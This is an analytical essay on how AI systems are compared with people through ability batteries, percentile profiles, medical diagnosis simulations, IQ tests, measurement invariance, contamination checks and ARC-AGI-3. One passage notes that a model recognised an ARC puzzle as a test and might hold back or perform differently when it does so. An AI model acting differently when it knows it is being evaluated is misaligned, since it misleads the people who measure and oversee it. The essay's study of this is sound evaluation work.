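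A different kind of average can punish gaps more severely. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root of the result, so one zero makes the whole average zero. Steady would get 8 and Forgetful 0. But if Forgetful earned just 1 point for memory storage, its geometric mean would be:

(10⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 7.9

It would then score almost the same as Steady again, even though its memory would still be nearly useless. The geometric mean would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0, which would hide a 30-point improvement in the ordinary total. Evaluators still need to look at the separate scores, whichever formula they use for the total.

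For superhuman systems, the upper limit on each score matters even more. Imagine the scale for each ability continued past 10, with 10 still standing for a highly proficient, well-educated adult. The next three systems are also invented.

| | All-rounder | Mathematician | Forgetful mathematician |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Mathematics | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Each of the other eight abilities | 10 | 10 | 10 |
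| **Total with a limit of 10 per ability** | **100** | **100** | **90** |
| **Total without a limit** | **100** | **140** | **130** |

The all-rounder and the mathematician get the same total with the limit, even though the mathematician is far beyond the adult level in mathematics. Without the limit, the forgetful mathematician beats the all-rounder by 30 points despite having no lasting memory. The limit stops a surplus in one ability from making up for a gap in another, which helps in deciding whether a system matches an adult in every respect. However, the limited total can't be used to measure how far a system exceeds an adult.

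Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. Their definition concerns the abilities that one well-educated person often has, not the combined skills of all such people. One of their sample calculus problems is to find the *k* for which the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equals 1 (the answer is 4). A system that could also solve problems beyond every living mathematician would get no extra credit. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in October 2025, so no later model can score higher on that part of the scale.

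### Percentiles in place of points

Google's framework does not produce a single total score. It also lists ten faculties, but they only partly overlap with those of Hendrycks and colleagues. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

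Google's researchers want to test each faculty with tasks that vary in format and difficulty, that developers have not seen, and that an independent body has checked. The comparison sample would be adults who have at least finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning, and the report would show both figures.

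A percentile has a clearer meaning than a point. The meaning of seven out of ten for reasoning depends on how someone divided up the ten points, while a score at the 95th percentile means that about 95% of the people tested did worse. But percentiles have a ceiling too, and Google's researchers say that even a system in the 99th percentile for all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

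They also leave speed out of the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and recommend measuring it separately for every kind of task. This choice can change a model's overall score. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left speed out, GPT-5 would have scored 54 of 90 points, or 60%, and GPT-4 would have stayed at about 27%.

A more serious difficulty is that many of the tests don't exist yet. In March 2026, Google's researchers found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the company started a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to fill them. A percentile profile is a good way to present results, but it leaves out any ability that the tasks don't test.

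### A diagnostic system against doctors

Professional tasks measure something people already care about. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is a good example because its developers published results under different conditions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The test-taker can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

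A language model that has the full case file answers the test-taker's requests and reveals nothing else. In early trials it replied "Not Available" when the published case had no result for a test. The test-taker could infer from this that it was on the wrong track, so the researchers had the model invent a plausible result instead. Physicians checked 508 of the model's replies, found 8 potentially problematic, and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis. A second language model grades the final answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the true diagnosis.

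MAI-DxO has a language model play five doctors at once. One ranks the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for errors. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on the nerves and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to a past stomach operation and a diet low in fruit, suggested scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

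The first version of the study compared MAI-DxO with 21 American and British generalists. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that these doctors could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. In the version published in *Science* in October 2026, the physicians who took the very hard cases could consult reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the new results, including results for a separate set of more typical emergency cases.

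| Version and cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| 2025, very hard cases, physicians without references | 80% | 20% |
| 2026, very hard cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the very hard cases, the ratio of MAI-DxO's accuracy to the physicians' fell from 4 to 2.3, although MAI-DxO's own score rose. Access to references is probably part of the reason, but the two versions may differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. On the emergency cases the ratio was 1.7. The score of a human comparison group depends on the conditions in which people work.

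None of these results shows that MAI-DxO is superhuman, because they compare it with generalists, who are not the best people at diagnosing rare diseases. In practice, a generalist with a baffling patient would refer the case to a specialist or ask a colleague. A stronger comparison would give each case to leading specialists in the relevant field and let them use their usual books and consult colleagues. The 2026 study does show that MAI-DxO outperforms generalist physicians by a wide margin in this simulation, even when the physicians can look things up.

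The size of such a lead varies from study to study. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another experiment, in which an OpenAI model received medical profiles and patient histories from emergency rooms. It gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. The two leads aren't directly comparable, because the cases, the model and the standard for a correct answer all differ from Microsoft's.

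It is also hard to tell from a professional test which ability produced the result. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's model o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and spent an average of $7,850 per patient on simulated tests and visits. With the imaginary panel of five doctors, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly and spent $2,397, less than the physicians' average of $2,963. In that configuration, the panel saved a lot of money but barely improved the diagnoses. Someone who saw only the comparison of 80% with 20% might have credited the panel with accuracy that came mostly from the model.

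A machine would also lose marks for noticing a disease that the published article had missed, because the grading model compares each diagnosis with the article's. The cases are public, so a model may have read some of them in training. Nori and colleagues therefore kept separate the 56 most recent cases, many of which were published after the models' training ended.

Even a perfect score on a diagnostic benchmark would not show that patients do better. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish whether the system improves patient outcomes, and Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

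### Matching the tests to the claim

A single kind of puzzle suits a narrow question studied in depth, such as how complicated a rule a system can discover. The examiner can keep adding rules after people can no longer find the answers, whereas a test of general knowledge is much harder to extend that far. The result supports at most a claim about one ability.

Broad batteries are best at finding gaps. If someone claims that a system outperforms every person on nearly all tasks, a memory score below the human median is strong evidence against the claim, however high the other nine scores are. Full marks for all ten abilities would not prove the claim, because the scale stops at the level of a proficient adult. The same battery is well suited to testing the more modest claim that a system can do whatever an ordinary educated person can do, provided that the examiner publishes all ten scores.

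Professional tasks are the natural way to test a claim about a job, and the people in the comparison should be as skilled as the claim requires. A comparison with generalists who can't consult books, for example, can show that an AI is better than those doctors, but not that it is better than any specialist. Google's researchers consider tests on real working tasks essential before a system is used, and would add a cognitive battery because it can help explain failures. If MAI-DxO missed a diagnosis in a hospital, separate tests of vision, memory and reasoning could help its developers find out whether it tends to misread scans, lose track of earlier results or settle on an explanation too soon.

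## Checking that a human test measures the same ability in a machine

A machine that passes the bar exam may lack other abilities a lawyer needs. Similarly, a machine that scores 115 on an IQ test may lack abilities that people with that score usually have. Psychologists have studied how people with an IQ of 115 do in class, at work and on other tests, but their research did not cover machines.

### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

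Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a program that answers IQ questions typed into a web page. It has about 960 lines of code and begins by looking for keywords. If a question contains "insert", "what" or "which" together with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series", the program treats it as a number series. It then checks whether the numbers fit one of a few common patterns, such as these from Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*:

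| Series | Pattern | Next number |
|---|---|:---:|
| 7, 10, 13, 16 | add 3 | 19 |
| 3, 6, 12, 24 | double | 48 |
| 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 | double and subtract 1 | 65 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 | add the last two numbers | 21 |
| 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 | add the last two numbers and 2 more | 32 |

The program could also find letters that complete several words. For example, one question was which two letters go in front of "de", "ke", "lt" and "trix". The program searched a list of 25,143 words for letters that completed all four, in this case "ma". It had no method for pictures, matrices, directions or odd-one-out questions. When it couldn't attempt a question with *n* options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/*n* of a mark, the average score from guessing.

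On eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, the program's IQ ranged from 95 to 112.5. On four other tests it scored 59, 60, 84 and 108, and the average of all twelve was 96.27. These figures overstate the program's ability, because Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form it could read, and several of the tests came from websites. Even so, a program with only two skills scored close to the human average. A person who can continue the last series in the table can usually follow directions to a shop, but the program could only guess the answers to questions about directions.

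Sanghi and Dowe suggested that some people might conclude that the program is intelligent. Another possible conclusion is that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little intelligence. Unlike a judge in the imitation game, the examiner does not consider earlier replies.

### Detterman's challenge

In February 2011, soon after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued a challenge in the journal *Intelligence*, which he edited. As Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recount, he offered to have the journal's board and other intelligence researchers make a special battery of tests that would give a computer "an actual IQ score". Programmers could see the types of test in advance at the first level of the challenge but not at the second, and only a computer that passed the second could count as truly intelligent. Detterman doubted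 that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that the 2003 program had already passed tests it hadn't seen before. It was a third-year student's project and took about a quarter of a semester's work. They accepted that Detterman's board could find tests that most people pass and the program fails, but programmers would then improve the program and the board would need new tests. Websites go through the same cycle with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human. When programs learn to read them, the sites need harder ones, which some brilliant people struggle with. A battery chosen because machines fail it tests whether the test-taker is human, as the imitation game does.

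Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also objected that machines have no norm sample. Programmers can make a machine behave in almost any way, so there is no average machine. They can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. Item difficulties estimated from people's answers therefore may not apply to machines, and a test's connection with *g* may not either. For example, completing series is a very good indicator of *g* in people, but a simple program can do it. People read distorted letters without thinking, but this was hard for the programs of 2012.

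They would prefer to define difficulty mathematically. In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and a colleague made a test of series, defining the difficulty of each as roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. People's scores on the test correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But the 2003 program did slightly better on it than people did, so an exact definition of difficulty doesn't guarantee that a test measures intelligence in a machine.

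In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues summarise a 2016 survey of about thirty programs that take intelligence tests. The earliest was Evans's ANALOGY, and one of the most ambitious was Spaun, a simulated brain with 2.5 million neurons. Very few of the programs handled more than one kind of test, and programmers had often hand-coded much of the solution. The survey concluded that we can learn little about how challenging a problem is by comparing such a program's overall score with people's.

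Even a varied battery may not help, because a programmer can write what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a "big switch", a small program that recognises each type of problem and passes it to a specialised solver. Sanghi and Dowe's program was a switch with two solvers. To make such programs harder to write, the survey recommended generating new items with software, combining existing problems, and presenting each problem in several ways.

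Large language models have weakened this objection. The same model can continue a series, define a word and follow directions, although nobody wrote a program specifically for any of these tasks. But a model that can do many kinds of tasks may still get answers right or wrong for different reasons than a person does, so its score may not measure the same ability.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a similar problem when they give a test to a new group of people, for example in another language. Before comparing the groups' scores, they check for measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

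F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is a score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability behind it, g is the test-taker's group, and F gives the probability of each possible range of scores. The equation says that once we know a test-taker has ability y, learning the group as well doesn't change what scores we should expect. (The small g has nothing to do with the general factor *g*.)

The simplest model of how an ability produces a score has one factor:

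X = a + λξ + e

The constant a is the average score of test-takers whose ability is 0. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the score rises when ability rises by one unit. Everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a confusing sentence, goes into e. In this model, full invariance requires a, λ and the spread of e to be the same in both groups. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only λ to be the same.

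Suppose that a test has two parts, number series and vocabulary. Set the scale of ξ so that people have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and leave out e, which is 0 on average. These loadings are invented:

| | People | Machines |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Number series | 10 + 4ξ | 10 + ξ |
| Vocabulary | 10 + 2ξ | 10 + ξ |
| **Total** | **20 + 6ξ** | **20 + 2ξ** |
| Ability of a test-taker with a total of 26 | 1 | 3 |

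A person and a machine both get 26 points. For the person, 20 + 6ξ = 26, so ξ is 1, which corresponds to an IQ of 115. For the machine, 20 + 2ξ = 26, so ξ is 3, which corresponds to an IQ of 145. But an examiner who looks up the total in the human norms would give both an IQ of 115. The test underrates the machine because the machine's answers depend less on the ability than people's answers do.

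The test can also overrate a machine. Suppose machines have read so much that they get 6 extra points for vocabulary, regardless of how well they reason. Their total is now 26 + 2ξ, so a machine with 26 points has an ability of 0, or an IQ of 100, but the human norms still give it 115. An examiner who sees only the total can't tell which case applies, so researchers have to estimate a and λ from many test-takers' answers in each group.

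Sühr and colleagues show how such a check works with a personality questionnaire. One item asks people how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and treated the results as if they came from 100 people, the loading was 0.25. Because the scores are standardised, the squared loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which was 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

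The example shows how invariance can fail, but it is weak evidence about intelligence tests. It concerns a personality trait, and repeated answers from one model are a doubtful substitute for a population. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the analysis had to leave them out.

### The case against using human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of 0 wouldn't mean it was dead. Similarly, a model given an IQ test will get a score, but test-makers established what that score means by studying people. The model isn't from that population, and it may not have the trait the test is meant to measure.

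They argue that invariance can also fail between two models. By their count, MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Training a model on legal questions will therefore raise its average score far more than training it on chemistry questions, but it would be absurd to say that the legal training had made the model more generally intelligent. In the formula, the training has raised a for some items and left ξ unchanged.

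Sühr and colleagues accept that a leaderboard can rank models and encourage progress. They cite experiments in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed on the new images, but their ranking did not. They add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. This condition is strict, since competing companies train their models on different data. It also counts against comparisons with people, who have learnt from something else entirely. A model that beats a human sample on one task may therefore lose to it on the next.

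The argument is convincing against treating a machine's IQ as an amount of a human trait. It is weaker against giving people and a machine the same items and reporting what percentage of the people the machine outscored. That percentage describes performance on those items under those conditions, whatever ability produced the answers. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that such comparisons can offer valuable insights. They object to the further claim that the machine has the other abilities that people with high scores usually have.

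### Whether abilities go together in models

That inference is reasonable for people partly because their abilities are correlated. If the same abilities were correlated in the same way across models, a high score on one test would also be evidence about a model's other abilities. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. In the first, which it calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. In the second, a single general ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common.

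Early studies disagreed about how many abilities there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) studied 591 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), Ilić and Gignac first tried to group the tests by the abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but that grouping didn't fit the data. A statistical model with one general factor and one narrower factor did fit. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

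*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a large general factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The study treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all the correlations between benchmarks are positive, but the one between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions is only 0.04. Some of that paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models.

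A general factor among models need not have the same cause as *g* in people. Language models vary widely in size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so mixing small and large models in one sample produces correlations between tasks that may have little else in common. In the same way, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary in a sample of people aged 2 to 40, because both grow with age.

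Kearns measured how much of the correlation between tasks comes from model size, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks. The tasks included spotting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains a substantial part of the correlation, but not all of it. Many of the models may also be adapted versions of the same few originals, which would make the sample less varied than the number of models suggests.

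The number of factors found in such data also depends on the analysis. Using straight-line relations between ability and score, Kearns found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In a new model that included size and used S-shaped relations, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes the loss of the dominant factor to including size. But a version with the S-shaped relations and without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the shape of the curve probably matters more.

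Unlike these studies, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models' abilities form the same groups as people's. Hou and colleagues gave 54 open models text versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology and compared the results with data from the original human studies. The first principal component, the factor most widely shared across tasks, explained 39% of the variation and correlated with model size at about 0.80. The researchers then sorted the tasks into five groups based on human psychology, such as working memory and social reasoning. If these groups also described models, a model's scores on two working-memory tasks should help predict its score on a third.

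Adding the groups of tasks to a prediction from the general factor did not reliably improve it. The error fell by 3%, with an uncertainty range from 6% worse to 6% better, and about one in seven random groupings of the tasks did at least as well. Some individual correlations also differed between people and models. Two working-memory tasks had a correlation of 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. The correlation between repeating digits and naming colours despite a conflicting word was 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models.

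The errors differed even more clearly than the correlations:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 33% | 75% |
| Repeat three digits backwards | 96% | 61% |
| Name a colour label beside a matching colour word | 98% | 93% |
| Name a colour label beside a conflicting colour word | 93% | 56% |

For people, repeating three digits backwards is much easier than repeating nine forwards. For these models it was harder, much as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had warned. The digits stayed visible to the models, so they could repeat them forwards by copying. A high digit-span score therefore doesn't show how much a model can hold in mind, which is what the test measures in people.

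These results may not apply to the strongest systems. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and only nine of the models in their comparison by size had 27 billion parameters or more. On the colour task, those nine were much closer to people than the smaller models were. No human took the text versions, so some of the differences between people and models may come from changes to the tasks. Still, the study gives no reason to assume that a grouping found in people will predict what a model can do.

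### A claim that human theory fails completely

Reddy (2025) makes the stronger claim, in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy tested models including GPT-5 on four abilities from the theory and scored each answer twice, first by whether it exactly matched the key and then by whether a second AI model judged that it contained the right idea. The correlation between the two sets of marks was only 0.175, and Reddy concludes that human intelligence tests cannot measure such systems.

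But the low correlation is between two ways of marking the same answers. In Reddy's example, a model asked for the capital of France replies with a sentence about Paris instead of the single word. The reply gets 0 for exact match and full marks from the judge. A human examiner would accept the sentence too, so the example shows only that exact matching is a poor way to mark wordy answers.

The results on general knowledge look like a scoring fault. Every model got 100% for exact matches on these questions, while the judge gave them between 25% and 62%. The judge should also accept any answer that exactly matches a correct key, and the Paris example should have brought the exact-match figure below 100%. The abstract describes exact-match accuracy on knowledge as both close to zero and perfect. Reddy calculates that eight models would all get perfect marks by chance with a probability of about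 10⁻¹²⁰, but this assumes that each model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and models that knew the answers would have a much higher chance.

The reported IQs are no more reliable. The judge gave GPT-5 higher marks than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet GPT-5's IQ was 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 121.4. A second statistical method put Gemini 2.5 Flash at 80.7. The study tested no people on its questions, so it couldn't check whether the questions had the same loadings in people and models. Reddy may be right that the theory doesn't fit language models, but Hou and colleagues' comparison of task groupings is much better evidence on that point.

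### Strange intelligence

Philosophers have questioned whether a single scale of intelligence could fit both people and machines, even with better data. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An agent is more generally intelligent if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. There are very many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any overall score depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, as the ranking of Steady and Forgetful did.

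Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people rarely do. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after a change to the image that no person would notice. Such an error would place the system far below us if intelligence were a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool people and might look just as ridiculous to a creature that doesn't see them. Nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence.

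They also argue that a high score on IQ puzzles gives no reason to credit a machine with a wider set of abilities, because the puzzles at best correlate with those abilities in humans. One bizarre failure likewise gives no reason to deny that a machine is highly capable.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Scores on common benchmarks are strongly correlated across models, so one number keeps much of the information. The general factor explained 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks but only 39% in CogBattery's 13 more varied tasks. The two studies used different models, so the variety of tasks may not fully explain the difference, but one would expect such a difference if benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what a system might do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about weights doesn't depend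 on these figures and applies to any scale meant to rank a chess program, a person and a language model by overall intelligence.

### When a prediction is enough

Defenders of testing can argue that a score doesn't have to measure the same ability in machines and people, as long as it predicts how well a machine will do at other tasks. Kearns notes that computer scientists tend to value predictive accuracy over explanation.

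The invented two-part test illustrates this reply. Suppose that results on some new task are 50 + 10ξ for people and machines alike. An examiner who uses the equation for people will expect a machine with a total of 26 to score 60, because a person with that total has an ability of 1. But the machine will score 80, because its ability is 3. An examiner who has tested many machines on both the test and the task can find the right equation for machines, 50 + 5 × (total − 20), and predict 80. The test can therefore predict machines' results without measurement invariance, but not with human norms.

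There is good evidence that some benchmark scores predict others. Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model. These numbers predicted results on more complex tasks better than model size or training computation did. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also uses three dimensions for most of its predictions, although a single factor explains almost 70% of the variation in its data.

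Kearns set a harder test that is closer to the problem of measuring superhuman systems. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, fitted an equation to the weakest 80% of scores on the remaining task, and predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 when the prediction used model size alone, 1.47 with the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 1.16 with Kearns's own. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The error also varied widely between tasks. With Kearns's method, it was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 for working out when someone could have gone somewhere. Abilities estimated from 18 tasks can therefore predict scores very well on one new task and badly on another, especially among the best models.

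All of this evidence comes from tests written for machines or adapted for them. To show that a human intelligence test has predictive value for machines, researchers would have to give it to many models from different developers, then use test scores to predict how well newer, stronger models do on other kinds of tasks, such as diagnosing patients or completing a month-long project. The predictions should be better than those based on model size or release date alone. If the researchers also want to use the human norms, they need to give people both the test and the tasks, and show that the same equation relates test scores to task results in people and machines.

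Sühr and colleagues would ask for more evidence before anyone called the result intelligence. The score should relate to other variables as the human trait does, and the researchers should predict relations that would be very unlikely if their theory were false. A correlation with another supposed test of machine intelligence isn't enough, because both scores may only reflect how much computation went into training.

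Researchers can also copy a model, which psychologists can't do with a person, then train one copy on matrix puzzles and test both on unrelated tasks, such as diagnosing patients. If the trained copy gains 20 IQ points on the puzzles but diagnoses no more patients correctly than the other, its higher puzzle score doesn't predict better diagnosis.

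## Giving the test fairly and recording more than right answers

A model that practises on matrix puzzles may gain 20 IQ points without getting better at anything else. If its training data contained the test's puzzles and answers, it could gain even more by remembering them. The examiner therefore has to consider what the model saw before the test. The examiner also has to decide how to present the questions, how much time and help to allow, and how many attempts to count.

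### Public and unpublished questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a puzzle with a published solution may well be included. Outsiders can rarely inspect the data, but they can compare a model's score on public questions with its score on similar unpublished questions.

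Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, does this with IQ tests. It gives models a public puzzle test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, and an unpublished "offline" test. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives results from April 2025, each the average of a model's seven most recent attempts:

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Difference |
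|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, text version | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro, vision version | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

About 1 person in 120 has an IQ of 136 or higher, while about 1 in 7 scores 116 or higher. Anyone who saw only o3's public result would have placed it in the much smaller group.

Contamination would produce such a gap, but so would a difference in difficulty. Giving both tests to the same group of people would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty. If they averaged 105 on the public test and 95 on the offline one, difficulty would account for 10 of o3's 20 points. CryptoSlate complains that Tracking AI has not explained how it converts raw scores to IQs. The article's own account of the method is also unclear. It describes a prompt with four options from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly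 Agree", which would suit an opinion survey but not a puzzle.

Chance also affects the scores, and the site published no margins of error. Suppose a model's IQ varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of seven attempts then has a standard error of 10/√7, or about 3.8 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 5.3 points. On that assumption, luck alone would usually produce a gap of less than 11 points, so it could explain Llama 4 Maverick's 9-point gap but not o3's gap of 20.

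Models may also do well on a style of puzzle because they were trained on similar ones, even without having seen the answers, as people do after practice. The results for o1 Pro suggest that presentation matters too. The text version of a matrix puzzle describes the figures in words, so its writer has already picked out the relevant shapes and positions. In the vision version, the model has to find them in a picture. On the public test, o1 Pro scored 36 points lower with pictures, and its usual advantage on public questions disappeared. Perhaps its training data included discussions of the Mensa puzzles and it could recognise them only in words, or perhaps the pictures in the public test were harder to read.

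Redrawing the public puzzles with the same rules but different figures would be a cleaner check for contamination. Difficulty and format would hardly change, so a large drop in score would suggest that the model had memorized the originals.

By July 2026, contamination of the public test could no longer explain the top score. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an IQ of 136 on the offline test, 20 points above o3's earlier score on that test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130. The vision version of GPT-5.6 also scored 136, so the test's format no longer seems to affect this model's score. In September, 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026) reported a perfect score of 151 on a Mensa test.

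An offline test doesn't stay private forever, though. To test a commercial model, the examiner has to send the questions to the company's computers, and Tracking AI has been doing this for well over a year. If a company keeps the questions, they may end up in a later model's training data.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests for AI, has tried to deal with this problem and a subtler one. Its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on coloured grids. A model receives each grid as rows of numbers and must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. The foundation scored models on secret puzzles, but these resembled the published ones. A developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The model would then do well on the secret puzzles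 without having seen any of them.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the foundation's newest test, gives a reason to think that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

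The example also shows that a model can recognise a test without being told it is one. It might then hold back, or work harder than it would for an ordinary user, so it may not show its usual ability.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should win, and how to give its moves. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels that build on one another, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, but made exceptions for tutorials.

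Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 for testing commercial models, whose makers must agree not to retain any data, and another 55 for its annual competition. It deliberately made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on one set would help less with the other. It also monitors the gap between public and private scores for signs of a leak. To interpret that gap, it has to know which set is harder, but its documents are inconsistent. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while the testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, which fits the paper's description better.

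For the human comparison, the foundation brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, who got the same instructions as the models and one attempt at each game. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the about ten people who tried it completed every level.

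That is the basis for the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games, but it doesn't mean that a typical person would. In the published records, 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games succeeded (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation lists the people who completed it from fewest actions to most, and takes the one in the middle as the human baseline. If four or five people finished, the baseline is the third. A model that completes the level gets:

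level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

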